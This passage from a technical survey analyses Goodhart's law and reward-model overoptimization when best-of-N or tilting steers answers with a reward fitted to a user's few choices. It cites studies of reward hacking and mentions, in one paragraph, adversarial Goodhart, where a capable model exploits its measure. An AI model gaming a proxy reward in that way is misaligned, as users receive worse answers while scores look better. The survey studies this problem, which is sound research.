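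Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this regressional Goodhart, one of four mechanisms they distinguish. Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. They consider this unavoidable, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, describes it as the easiest form to beat: "just use Bayes!" Both are right, but about different losses, because Bayes' rule removes the disappointment but can't recover the difference between 0.71 and the 2.34 that a perfect estimate would have achieved.

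### When the user dislikes extremes

Now suppose that the user likes answers to be brief, formal or funny only up to a point. Her reward is the earlier one minus a penalty of 0.15 times the sum of the squared features, shifted so that the average answer is again worth zero. Suppose also that the two answers in each of her ten pairs were equally extreme, meaning that they had the same sum of squared features. The penalty then didn't affect her choices, and the estimate is as good as before. But the proxy is still linear, so it has no term for extremeness.

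An answer that scores z standard deviations above average on the proxy now has an average true reward of

c·z − 0.15(z² − 1)

where c is the cosine. To find the gain from best-of-N, average this over the distribution of the winner's score. The last two columns of the table give the results. With 5 features the gain peaks at 1.15 near N = 150, then slowly declines. With 64 features it peaks at about N = 5, is nearly gone at N = 64 and is well below zero at N = 1,000. The user would then be better off with a single unselected answer.

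The worse estimate peaks earlier because each step along it adds less of what the user wants while making the answer just as extreme. The formula reaches its maximum at z = c/0.3. For 5 features, that is 2.6 standard deviations above average, which only 0.5% of answers exceed. For 64 features, it is 1.0, which 16% exceed, so a handful of candidates is enough to pass it. Even with a perfect estimate of w, answers would eventually get worse, though only beyond N = 1,000.

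If the proxy also subtracted 0.15 times the squared length, there would be no decline, even with the 64-feature estimate. The decline happens because the proxy lacks this term, and having so few choices makes it start at a smaller N. The example also generously assumes that the two answers in each of the ten pairs are equally extreme. If they weren't, the difference would influence her choices in ways that a linear estimate can't represent. The cosines would then be about 0.75 and 0.16, and the 64-feature estimate would already do harm at N = 16.

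This is extremal Goodhart, Manheim and Garrabrant's second mechanism, in which selection moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. They mention a very similar case, in which a model leaves out higher-order terms because they are small in the observed data. *Embedded Agency* argues that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behavior changes sharply as optimization increases. Bayes' rule helps only if the prior allows for the missing term, and ten choices between ordinary answers would provide little evidence about its size.

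### What has to happen at the top of the ranking

The example follows a general rule. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write Q(u) for the average true reward of answers at rank u, where u is the share of the model's answers that score lower. Since the best of N ranks has density N·u^(N−1), the average true reward under best-of-N is

V(N) = ∫ Q(u)·N·u^(N−1) du

with u running from 0 to 1. At N = 64, half of the winners come from roughly the top 1% of answers. One more candidate changes the average mainly through the slope of Q near rank 1 − 1/N. If Q never falls, neither does V. A decline in V therefore requires that answers near the top of the proxy's ranking be worse, on average, than answers slightly below them.

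Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four patterns the true reward can follow as N grows: it rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They state that it can turn at most once, which is correct if Q itself turns at most once but not for every Q. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward then rises to 0.61 at N = 3, falls to 0.05 near N = 45 and climbs back to 0.63 at N = 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove instead that V has no more turns than Q.

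Accuracy on ordinary pairs is weak evidence of accuracy in the top 1%. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet best-of-N performance still declined. On real reward models, though, they found that pairwise accuracy predicted problems about as well as a direct measure of the top of the ranking. They tested 13 models, all trained on large pooled datasets, on five kinds of task with up to 32 candidates. The answers ranked in the top eighth were worse than average in 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all in code generation. The tasks have answers that a program can mark right or wrong. Ten choices about style are a much weaker basis for a proxy, so the low failure rate may not carry over to proxies built from them.

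### Qualities that the proxy omits

A proxy can leave out a dislike of extremes, but more often it omits an entire quality, such as whether an answer names its sources. The effect of this omission on best-of-N depends on how the missing quality varies with the proxy score.

If sources are equally common at every score, selection leaves their average unchanged, and the user keeps the full gain on the other qualities. If higher-scoring answers have steadily fewer sources, the loss grows in proportion to the gain, so the user benefits at every N or loses at every N, depending on which is larger. The true reward can rise first and fall later only if the same increase in score comes with a larger loss of sources at high scores than at low ones. Brevity could easily work this way, since a somewhat shorter answer might omit only padding, while the shortest of 64 might omit sources as well.

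Manheim and Garrabrant call this situation an "ignored additional cause" and don't count it as a fifth mechanism. An omitted factor that behaves like noise makes regressional Goodhart worse, and one with a nonlinear effect leads to extremal Goodhart.

Causal Goodhart, Manheim and Garrabrant's third mechanism, arises when someone acts on a measure that only correlates with the goal. Gao and colleagues apply it to reward models. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favor length, and selection then returns longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would classify most such cases differently, because they reserve the term for interventions, and best-of-N only selects among answers the model would have written anyway. Choosing a long candidate does help as long as the long candidates for that prompt really are more informative. Telling the model to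 write at length is more likely to break the correlation, because the model can comply by padding.

The fourth mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, occurs only when another agent exploits the measure for its own ends. Gao and colleagues did not expect it in their experiments because they considered their models too weak for such strategies, and they warned that their results might not hold for more capable models. In plain best-of-N, the model writes its candidates without seeing their scores, so it has little opportunity to exploit them.

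### Errors with heavy tails

The errors considered so far have been normally distributed, so very large ones are extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential function as the threshold rises. When a proxy's error is heavy-tailed, the very highest scores provide almost no information about quality.

Suppose an output scores 10, and this score is the sum of its true reward and an independent error. If both are standard normal, the most likely split is 5 each. Now suppose the true reward is still standard normal, but the probability density of large errors falls with the fourth power of their size. An error of 10 is then only 16 times less likely than an error of 5, while a true reward of 5 is about 270,000 times less likely than a true reward of 0. The output therefore almost certainly has an ordinary true reward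 and a huge error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. It models optimization as keeping only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold, then letting the threshold rise without limit. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a light enough tail, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward of the kept outputs grows without bound. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average returns to that of an unselected output. A moderate threshold usually gives a higher average than that, so the true reward rises and then falls as the threshold increases.

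Heavy tails also undermine KL divergence as a measure of how much harm optimization can do. Kwa and colleagues show that a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at almost no divergence, by making outputs with enormous scores slightly more common. (Best-of-N isn't free to do this, since N fixes how much more common each rank becomes.)

In an intermediate case, stricter selection stops affecting the average true reward past a certain threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) give an example in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, where the true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential distribution. They call it weak Goodhart when further optimization is useless and strong Goodhart when it does harm. Power-law errors can cause the strong form. By their rough rule for these errors, if the proxy and the true reward have a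 correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995.

These results are mostly about limits, and best-of-64 may be far from the limit. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from Student's t-distribution, whose tails get lighter as its degrees of freedom increase. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the true reward declined within 512 candidates at every level of correlation they tried. With 30, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall.

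If a reward fitted to ten choices is a weighted sum of base reward functions, whether its errors have heavy tails depends mainly on the shared base functions and what they omit, and only slightly on how many choices the user has made. The error that comes from the weights is a sum of the base scores, each multiplied by a fixed number. Poor weights make that error larger, but its tail can be heavy only if the base scores have heavy tails.

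The evidence on scores is fairly reassuring, though it comes from reward models trained on large pooled datasets. Kwa and colleagues found that Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 outputs of a Llama chat model were approximately normally distributed. They also ran an automated search for token sequences with extreme scores, but the best one it found scored only about two points above the average, and the chat model would almost never have produced it. Light-tailed scores like these make heavy-tailed errors unlikely, though they don't rule them out.

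If tails are light, and light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward are harmless, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on the true reward, because the features that earn undeserved points may be ones that people dislike. They acknowledge that Gao and colleagues' models may instead have had heavier tails than the public models.

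### Errors that depend on quality

Even an error that averages zero at every level of true reward can cause a decline. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is standard normal. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. High scores then come increasingly from mediocre outputs with lucky errors. As the threshold rises, the average true reward climbs to about 0.74, falls to about 0.31 and then creeps up toward 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the mediocre outputs a very high score still favors the best, which are worth 1.)

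Selecting the top-scoring output gives worse results when the errors are largest for bad answers. Gui and colleagues prove that with normal errors whose spread depends on the true reward, best-of-N converges on the level of reward where the spread is greatest. If that level is below average, a long search ends up worse than random selection. This could realistically happen with a reward estimated from ten choices, because the estimate is most uncertain for answers unlike any the user compared, and the strangest of 64 candidates may also be the worst. A correct posterior mean would account for this uncertainty, unlike a reward fitted without regard to it.

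*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a more extreme case, with heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest when the true reward is small. Raising the threshold drives the average true reward to its minimum. Surprisingly, the average falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so tail weight is a poor guide to the severity of overoptimization when errors and quality are linked.

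Dependence between the error and the true reward isn't always harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that if the two are jointly normal, the average true reward keeps growing with the threshold as long as the true reward has the larger variance. The linear example above fits this model, with errors that are negatively correlated with the true reward. The 64-feature estimate fails their condition because its error varies more than the true reward, but its gain rises too. For jointly normal variables, a positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward is enough for the average true reward to keep growing.

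Because of such links, the scores alone aren't enough to judge how far to trust the top of the ranking. A long upper tail may consist of excellent answers or of large errors. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) propose adjusting how cautious the selection rule is for each prompt, based on the shape of the upper end of the score distribution, and report better results than fixed rules. But when Gui and colleagues tried a simpler measure of the spread of top scores on pooled reward models, it did worse than chance at predicting which searches needed a limit.

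### When noisy choices point the estimate the wrong way

The linear example assumed that the user always chooses the answer she prefers. Each comparison then moves the estimate toward w, so the cosine is always positive. If she mistakenly chooses the answer she likes less, that comparison moves the estimate away from w. A few such mistakes on pairs where the answers differ greatly can outweigh the other comparisons and make the cosine negative. Even one extra candidate then makes the selected output worse for her on average. With a cosine of −0.2, the gain is −0.21 at N = 4 and −0.47 at N = 64.

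How often the estimate points away from what a user wants depends on which of her choices are mistaken. Suppose she makes ten choices and has a 27% chance of picking the worse answer each time, no matter how different the answers are. The estimate then points the wrong way for about 11% of users, whatever the number of features. With twenty choices, the share falls to 4%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes are concentrated on pairs that she values almost equally, where they matter less. If her rewards have a standard deviation of one unit among the AI's answers, she again picks the better answer about 73% of the time, but only about 3% of estimates point the wrong way.

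This is again what Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart, with more noise than signal for that user. Bayes' rule doesn't prevent it, because its guarantee holds only on average over users and the choices they might have made. Most estimates point roughly the right way, so the average gain still rises with N, and an experiment that reports only averages will not show the users for whom the best N is 1.

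## How the true gain depends on the number of comparisons and the strength of the search

A system estimates a user's reward better from twenty choices than from ten, and it relies more heavily on that estimate when it draws 1,000 candidates instead of 64. Researchers have measured how the number of comparisons and the strength of the search affect the true reward only for reward models trained on large pooled or synthetic datasets. The first measurements, from 2022, produced formulas that relate the true reward to the strength of the search, and a formula from 2026 also includes the number of comparisons.

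### Curves for the strength of the search

Small differences in human preference take a great many labels to measure, so Gao and colleagues had their gold model judge 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing, trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, and recorded the average gold score as they optimized harder against each proxy. By trial and error they arrived at two formulas:

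best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. In the best-of-N formula, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how soon it starts to fall. The gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), and is back to zero at twice that distance. A proxy with half the α and the same β peaks at half the distance, with a quarter of the gain.

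Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the search to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new scores well. These predictions are stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

The shape also makes sense because, for normally distributed scores, the expected highest score among N samples grows roughly in proportion to d. A benefit proportional to the proxy score therefore gives the term αd, and a cost proportional to the square of the score gives βd². The user who dislikes extremes in the earlier linear example has a reward of this form. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α to noise in the proxy, and most of β to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

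Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. The same divergence can therefore mean very different amounts of optimization under different methods. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of divergence.

These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the gold score on a single prompt can fall and then recover. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a small proxy returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From N = 100 to N = 1,000, the winner was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At N = 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the right answer.

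Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. More data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but they found that α and β do not scale as cleanly with data as with proxy size. Proxies trained on the fewest comparisons did little better than chance, which left almost nothing to fit. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693, on new comparisons, and the average loss after one pass over 2,000 comparisons was 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered it only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 lowered it to 0.655, so these proxies were limited by too little data rather than too little training.

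The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, using a large pooled dataset of summaries. Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as the divergence grew, and models allowed to move far from the original often did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The reinforcement learning formula above fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, like the best-of-N formula, fitted them about equally well.

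### A bound with two limits

Aouad and colleagues set out to describe both quantities at once, starting from a deliberately simple model. There is a large set of possible responses, and each one's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The system picks M pairs of responses without looking at their rewards, and the user chooses one response from each pair. Later, each response is available with probability p, independently of the rest. A base policy picks among the available responses without regard to reward. The steered policy may use the user's choices, but its average KL divergence from the base policy cannot exceed K nats. If the gain Δ is the average true reward of the steered policy minus μ, then

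Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The bound combines a search limit, σ√(2K), with a data limit, σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The gain cannot exceed the smaller of the two.

The proof of the search limit uses a standard inequality. For any distributions P and Q and any function f, the average of f under P is at most the KL divergence of P from Q plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under Q. Let P be the steered policy, Q the base policy, and f = t(R − μ), where R is the reward of the selected response and t is any positive number. Under the base policy, the selection has nothing to do with the rewards, so R is normal and the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. The inequality becomes

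tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, which minimizes the right side, gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K). This bound does not depend on the number of comparisons, so it holds even for a system that knows the user's tastes perfectly.

The number of comparisons limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Since the rewards are independent, the user's choices give no information about any other response, whose expected reward remains μ. The system can gain only by picking a response that the user has compared and that is available now, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. Let Z be the largest value of R − μ among them, or zero if none is positive. The gain is at most the average of Z, even if the system knows the compared responses' exact rewards.

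To bound that average, replace the maximum by a sum. Since Z is either zero or one of the values R − μ, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over the available compared responses. The average of this sum is at most 2pM·exp(t²σ²/2), so the average of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2). By Jensen's inequality, t times the average of Z is no more than the logarithm of that quantity, and therefore

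Δ ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t completes the proof. Because of the logarithm, extra data helps less and less as M grows. Doubling M doubles the pool of responses to choose from, which raises the pool's maximum only slightly.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a simple system can come close to the bound. The user compares every pair among √(2M) responses, rounded down, which produces a complete ranking. At deployment, the system draws a random subset of the available ranked responses, keeping the subset small enough to stay within the divergence budget, and returns the highest-ranked response in it. When M and K are large, the gain approaches σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}). When the amount of data limits the gain, this is below the upper bound by a factor of about √2.

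### The case of ten comparisons

Suppose a user makes ten noise-free choices and every response she compared is available later, so M = 10 and p = 1. The data limit is σ√(2 log 21), or 2.47σ. The construction ranks four responses, because √20 rounds down to 4, and returns the best. The expected maximum of four standard normal variables is 1.03, so the gain is 1.03σ. The table gives the same calculation for larger datasets, with gains in units of σ.

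| Comparisons | Data limit | Responses ranked | Gain from the construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.47 | 4 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 3.26 | 14 | 1.70 |
| 600 | 3.77 | 34 | 2.09 |
| 300,000 | 5.16 | 774 | 3.17 |

Much of the gap at M = 10 comes from loose steps in the proof. The best of 20 independent responses gives an average gain of only 1.87σ, so no system could reach 2.47σ even if it saw all 20 rewards. The construction also uses only six of the ten comparisons, to rank four responses. All ten would be enough to rank five, for a gain of 1.16σ. The achievable gain from ten comparisons of this kind therefore lies between 1.16σ and 1.87σ.

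The search limit exceeds the data limit once N reaches about e(1 + 2M), or 56 for ten comparisons. Best-of-64 is slightly past this point. Beyond it, more search doesn't raise the theorem's bound, but the theorem doesn't predict that the true reward will fall. Its proxy is the posterior mean, so a longer search cannot lower the true reward on average.

In Aouad and colleagues' model, a proxy that contains no information about the user is also harmless, because the system then returns an ordinary response worth μ on average. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a related model and describe conditions under which a very capable agent that optimizes an arbitrary reward produces much worse outcomes than random behavior would. In such an environment, a moderate search can produce good outcomes while a stronger one produces a catastrophe.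 This cannot happen in Aouad and colleagues' model, because a high proxy score never makes a response worse than average.

The theorem extends to noisy choices under the Bradley-Terry model, but its guarantee is much weaker at realistic dataset sizes. The construction now ranks responses by how often they win, and the proof subtracts an allowance for ranking errors. If the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, is one Bradley-Terry unit, this allowance falls below σ only with around 10⁷⁰ comparisons. For smaller datasets, the proof uses a single comparison, which gives a gain of 0.36σ if the choice is noisy and 0.56σ if it isn't. A system could surely do better than that with ten noisy choices, but the theorem doesn't establish how much better.

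### What the experiment measured

To test the formula on language models, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on datasets of 600 or more comparisons. Each proxy then ranked 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each dataset size, they tried values of N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gain in gold score over a single unselected response.

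For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, they fitted four curves of the form a + b·f(M) to the peak gains from ten dataset sizes. R² is the share of the variation that a curve explains.

| f(M) | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The result clearly rules out gains proportional to M or √M, but it doesn't distinguish √log M from log M. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M rises only from 2.53 to 3.55, a range narrow enough that it is almost linear in log M. At the ten values of M tested, a linear function of one explains about 99.8% of the variation in the other, so any data that fit one will fit the other nearly as well.

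Larger proxies gave somewhat better evidence for √log M over log M. With noise-free labels, statistical tests favored √log M for both the 1.7-billion and the 4-billion proxy, but they found no significant difference for the smallest proxy in any setting. With noisy labels, about a third of which disagreed with the gold scores, log M even fitted slightly better (under best-of-N, 0.954 against 0.951 for √log M). Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced best-of-N with exponential tilting, which gives each sampled response a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score.

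The recorded gain is the peak over all values of N, which was located using the gold scores. The curves therefore show how high the peak is, but not how steeply the reward falls after it. An operator who can't observe the true reward would have to guess the best N and would usually gain less.

The second feature is that every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Each training update used 600 comparisons, so the proxy with the least data took one training step and the proxy with the most took 500. Part of the rise at the low end may come from the extra training steps as well as the extra data, although the repeated passes in Gao and colleagues' experiment suggest that extra steps alone add little.

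Most importantly, the test prompts were new, so none of their responses were among those the user's stand-in had compared. Under the theorem, p and the data limit are then both zero, and the proxies should have gained nothing. All of their gain came from generalization, which the theorem's model excludes. The good fit shows that peak gains grow about as slowly as they would in a simple selection task, but not that they do so for the reason given in the proof.

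### Whether the law applies to one user

The experiment resembles personalization in that a single judge with consistent tastes made all the comparisons. But even its smallest dataset had 600 comparisons, 60 times as many as a user making ten choices. On the scale of √log M, 10 is about as far from 600 as 600 is from 300,000, the size of the largest dataset.

The two best-fitting formulas also give different predictions at ten comparisons. Suppose both match the same gains at 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The drop in gain from 600 comparisons to ten would then be 99% as large as the rise from 600 to 300,000 under √log M, and 66% as large under log M. If Gao and colleagues' threshold of about 2,000 comparisons holds for other models, neither prediction is very useful, because a general-purpose proxy trained on ten choices would perform at about chance.

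Applied directly, the theorem gives too low a bound on a new user's gain. She makes her ten choices on ten prompts and then asks about something else. She has compared none of the 64 candidate responses, so p = 0 and the bound is zero. But the volunteers tested by Shenfeld and colleagues usually preferred personalized answers on new prompts.

The difference comes from assuming that rewards are independent. With shared base reward functions, like those of Shenfeld and colleagues or Bose and colleagues, a user's click on a short answer about gardening also changes the estimated reward of every short answer about tax law. The number of responses the user has compared then no longer limits the system.

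### What takes the place of M

If the reward is a weighted sum of J base functions, the important quantity is the number of comparisons per base function, M/J. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyze this case under the Bradley-Terry model with known base functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the fitted weights is at most a constant times

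√((J + log(1/δ))/M)

The error here is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward difference over the pairs the user compared. Halving it takes four times as many choices, regardless of the number of possible answers.

*One for All* (2022) finds a similar count for a model in which each user has their own ideal point and all users share one way of measuring distance. Leaving out constants and logarithms, each of U users needs J + J²/U comparisons, where J here is the number of dimensions. The J²/U term is each user's share of the comparisons needed to learn the shared measure of distance, so it shrinks as more people contribute. Each user still needs J comparisons to locate their own ideal point. By this count, ten choices are barely enough for eight dimensions.

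Under these assumptions, the gain in the earlier linear example is the expected maximum of the N scores multiplied by a cosine that depends on M and J, rather than the smaller of two limits. With eight base functions and ten choices, the cosine is 0.69, and best-of-64 gains 1.62σ. Increasing the number of choices to twenty raises the gain to 1.88σ. Keeping ten choices but searching 1,000 candidates instead raises it from 1.62σ to 2.24σ. So more data helps at any search strength, and vice versa, as long as the base functions capture what the user wants.

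Zhu and colleagues' bound covers only the kinds of difference that appeared in the comparisons. If the answers in each pair were equally formal, for example, the error in the weight on formality can be arbitrarily large. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any M, there are cases where always picking the answer with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in average true reward. Ten comparisons with eight base functions leave many kinds of difference poorly covered, so M/J overstates how much the system has learned unless the pairs are well chosen.

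A more general upper bound depends on information instead of the number of comparisons. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) consider an analyst who calculates many statistics and reports the most interesting one. They prove that the reported value overstates the truth on average by at most σ√(2I), where σ measures the noise in each statistic and I is the mutual information, in nats, between the analyst's selection and the noise. I is zero if she decides in advance which statistic to report, and log m if she reports the largest of m independent and equally noisy statistics.

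The same inequality applies when users' rewards replace the noise. If the set of candidates is fixed, and every candidate's reward varies across users around the same average with a standard deviation of σ, the system can do better than average only by using what it has learned about this user. Its gain is at most σ√(2I), where I is the information its selection contains about her rewards. That information has to come from her choices. Marklund and colleagues make the same point about proxies in general, which cannot contain more information about the true reward than the data that produced them.

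Ten binary choices contain at most ten bits, or 6.93 nats, which limits the true gain to 3.72σ. The search limit for best-of-64 is lower, at 2.52σ, so in principle ten perfectly informative choices could be enough to fully use 64 candidates. Real choices contain less information. At 0.16 bits per choice, the earlier figure for answers one Bradley-Terry unit apart, ten choices contain at most 1.11 nats, which lowers the ceiling to 1.49σ.

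| What ten choices can reveal | Data term (nats) | Ceiling with best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rewards, compared responses available | 3.04 | 2.47σ |
| Independent rewards, new prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Any shared structure, ten full bits | 6.93 | 2.52σ (search limit) |
| Any shared structure, rewards one unit apart | 1.11 | 1.49σ |

The limits in the third and fourth rows hold for any set of base functions. They can rise only if σ does, for example because the search finds candidates on which users disagree more strongly. With shared structure, the data term can grow in proportion to M rather than to log M, so the first few choices may help far more than the law fitted to pooled-scale data suggests. However, these are upper limits, and a real method may fall well short of them.

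### When finite data are enough to select well

Whether any amount of data is enough depends on which rewards are possible. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, settle this question for rewards of 1 (acceptable) or 0 (unacceptable). For almost every prompt, the base model produces an acceptable answer with probability at least γ. The learner trains on m prompts, each with k sampled answers, all labeled. It then receives a new prompt with k new answers and has to pick an acceptable one with probability at least 1 − ε.

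Their criterion is the alignment dimension. Given d pairs of answers, each pair belonging to some prompt, there are 2^d ways to mark one answer in every pair as acceptable and the other as unacceptable. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which, in some set of d pairs, every one of these markings agrees with a possible reward function. It therefore counts how many either-or preferences can vary independently. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner can succeed with finite data if and only if this number is finite.

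If rewards are independent and new prompts never run out, the alignment dimension is infinite, which agrees with the zero in the table above. Shared base functions make it finite. If an answer is acceptable when its weighted sum of J base functions exceeds a threshold, the weights must score the acceptable answer in each pair above the other. Picking the acceptable answer is then a linear classification problem with J weights, so the dimension is at most J. With eight base functions, for example, at most eight such preferences can vary freely.

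The alignment dimension can be small even when the reward is impossible to learn. Hanneke and colleagues give an example with two possible answers to each prompt. The first is always acceptable, and the second is acceptable on some prompts in a completely unpredictable pattern. The pattern can't be learned from any finite dataset, but the learner can succeed without it by returning the first answer whenever that is among the candidates. If the first answer is missing and the pool contains any acceptable answer, the second must be acceptable. The alignment dimension is zero in this example, but a system that first fits a reward and then maximizes it may mistake the second answer for an acceptable one and return it.

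When the dimension is finite, the learner trains a model to compare two answers, then runs a tournament among the k candidates and returns the one with the most wins. Suppose that B of the candidates are unacceptable and that the model correctly compares every acceptable answer with every unacceptable one. Each acceptable answer then beats all B unacceptable ones, while each unacceptable answer can beat at most the other B − 1, so the winner is acceptable. This holds regardless of which answer wins when both are acceptable or both are unacceptable.

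Every mixed pair has to come out right, and the number of pairs grows with the square of k. This is why, leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the number of training prompts is

(k²/ε)·(d + log(1/δ))

where δ is the allowed probability that training fails. For 64 candidates, a dimension of eight and an error rate of 10%, the term k²d/ε alone is about 330,000 prompts, each with 64 labeled answers. As a guide to what ten choices can do, the number is useless, but it shows that their guarantee becomes more expensive as the search gets longer.

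It is unclear whether the task itself requires more data as k grows. The lower bound from Hanneke and colleagues proves failure only if the dimension exceeds 4mk². A larger k makes this condition harder to meet, partly because each training prompt then comes with more labels. They leave open the optimal amount of data, as well as the case of real-valued rewards with one comparison per prompt, which is the form a user's ten clicks take.

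## How different steering methods use the estimated reward

Once a system has fitted a reward to a user's ten choices, it can use that reward to rank finished answers or to make high-scoring answers or tokens more likely. It can also push the model's internal state in a preferred direction, or search for a prompt that produces high scores. These methods rely on different properties of the estimate, so an error that is harmless in one can be harmful in another.

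| Method | What it changes | What it needs from the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Which finished answer the user sees | The order of the candidates |
| Exponential tilting, soft best-of-N | The probability of each finished answer | The size of reward differences |
| Reward-guided decoding | The choice of each token | The size of reward differences between unfinished answers |
| Activation steering | The model's hidden state | A direction and a strength |
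| Prompt optimization | The instructions the model reads | The average score under each prompt |

### Best-of-N needs only a ranking

Best-of-N uses the fitted rewards only to rank the candidates, so the size of the rewards doesn't matter. An estimation error does harm only if it puts the wrong candidate first.

The pool of candidates also limits best-of-N, which can only return an answer the model has sampled. Best-of-64 therefore makes any answer at most 64 times as likely as it was under the original model. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FleetPilot*, count this limit as a weakness, since a larger pool takes more computation to generate and score. The limit also gives some protection when the proxy is unreliable, because even the worst selection is something the original model might have written anyway. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized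 Alignment*, consider best-of-N too slow for personalized writing, which is one reason to consider alternatives.

### Exponential tilting and soft best-of-N

Exponential tilting raises or lowers the probability of every answer according to its reward:

π_λ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(λ r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the original model, r is the proxy reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The steering strength λ is a single number, unrelated to the user weights called λ in the description of PReF. If one answer's reward is one unit higher than another's, tilting with λ = 1 multiplies its odds relative to the other answer by e, or about 2.7.

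The formula solves an optimization problem. Suppose an operator wants a high average proxy reward but puts a price of 1/λ on each nat of divergence from the original model. For any distribution π, the average reward minus this cost equals

(log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π_λ)) / λ

Only the KL term depends on π, and it is never negative, so the best choice is π = π_λ. Tilting is therefore optimal for the proxy, but not necessarily for the user.

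Computing Z(x) would require a sum over all possible answers. Soft best-of-N avoids this by drawing N candidates and returning candidate i with probability proportional to exp(λ r_i). With λ = 0 it returns a random candidate, and as λ grows it turns into ordinary best-of-N. Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, prove that its output approaches the tilted distribution as N increases. The KL divergence of the tilted distribution from soft best-of-N is at most

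log(1 + V/N)

where V is the variance of exp(λr) under the original model, divided by the square of its mean. If the proxy scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, then V = exp(λ²s²) − 1. With 64 candidates, the bound is 0.03 nats for λs = 1 but 11.8 nats for λs = 4, which guarantees nothing useful.

Randomizing among the high scorers keeps one overrated candidate from always winning. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a modest benefit from this in a test on robot-control models. With 75 candidates, strongly favoring high scores led to choosing overestimated candidates, while favoring them only very weakly wasted the information in the scores. No single strength did best on both performance measures under every type of error.

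### Why the same λ steers two users differently

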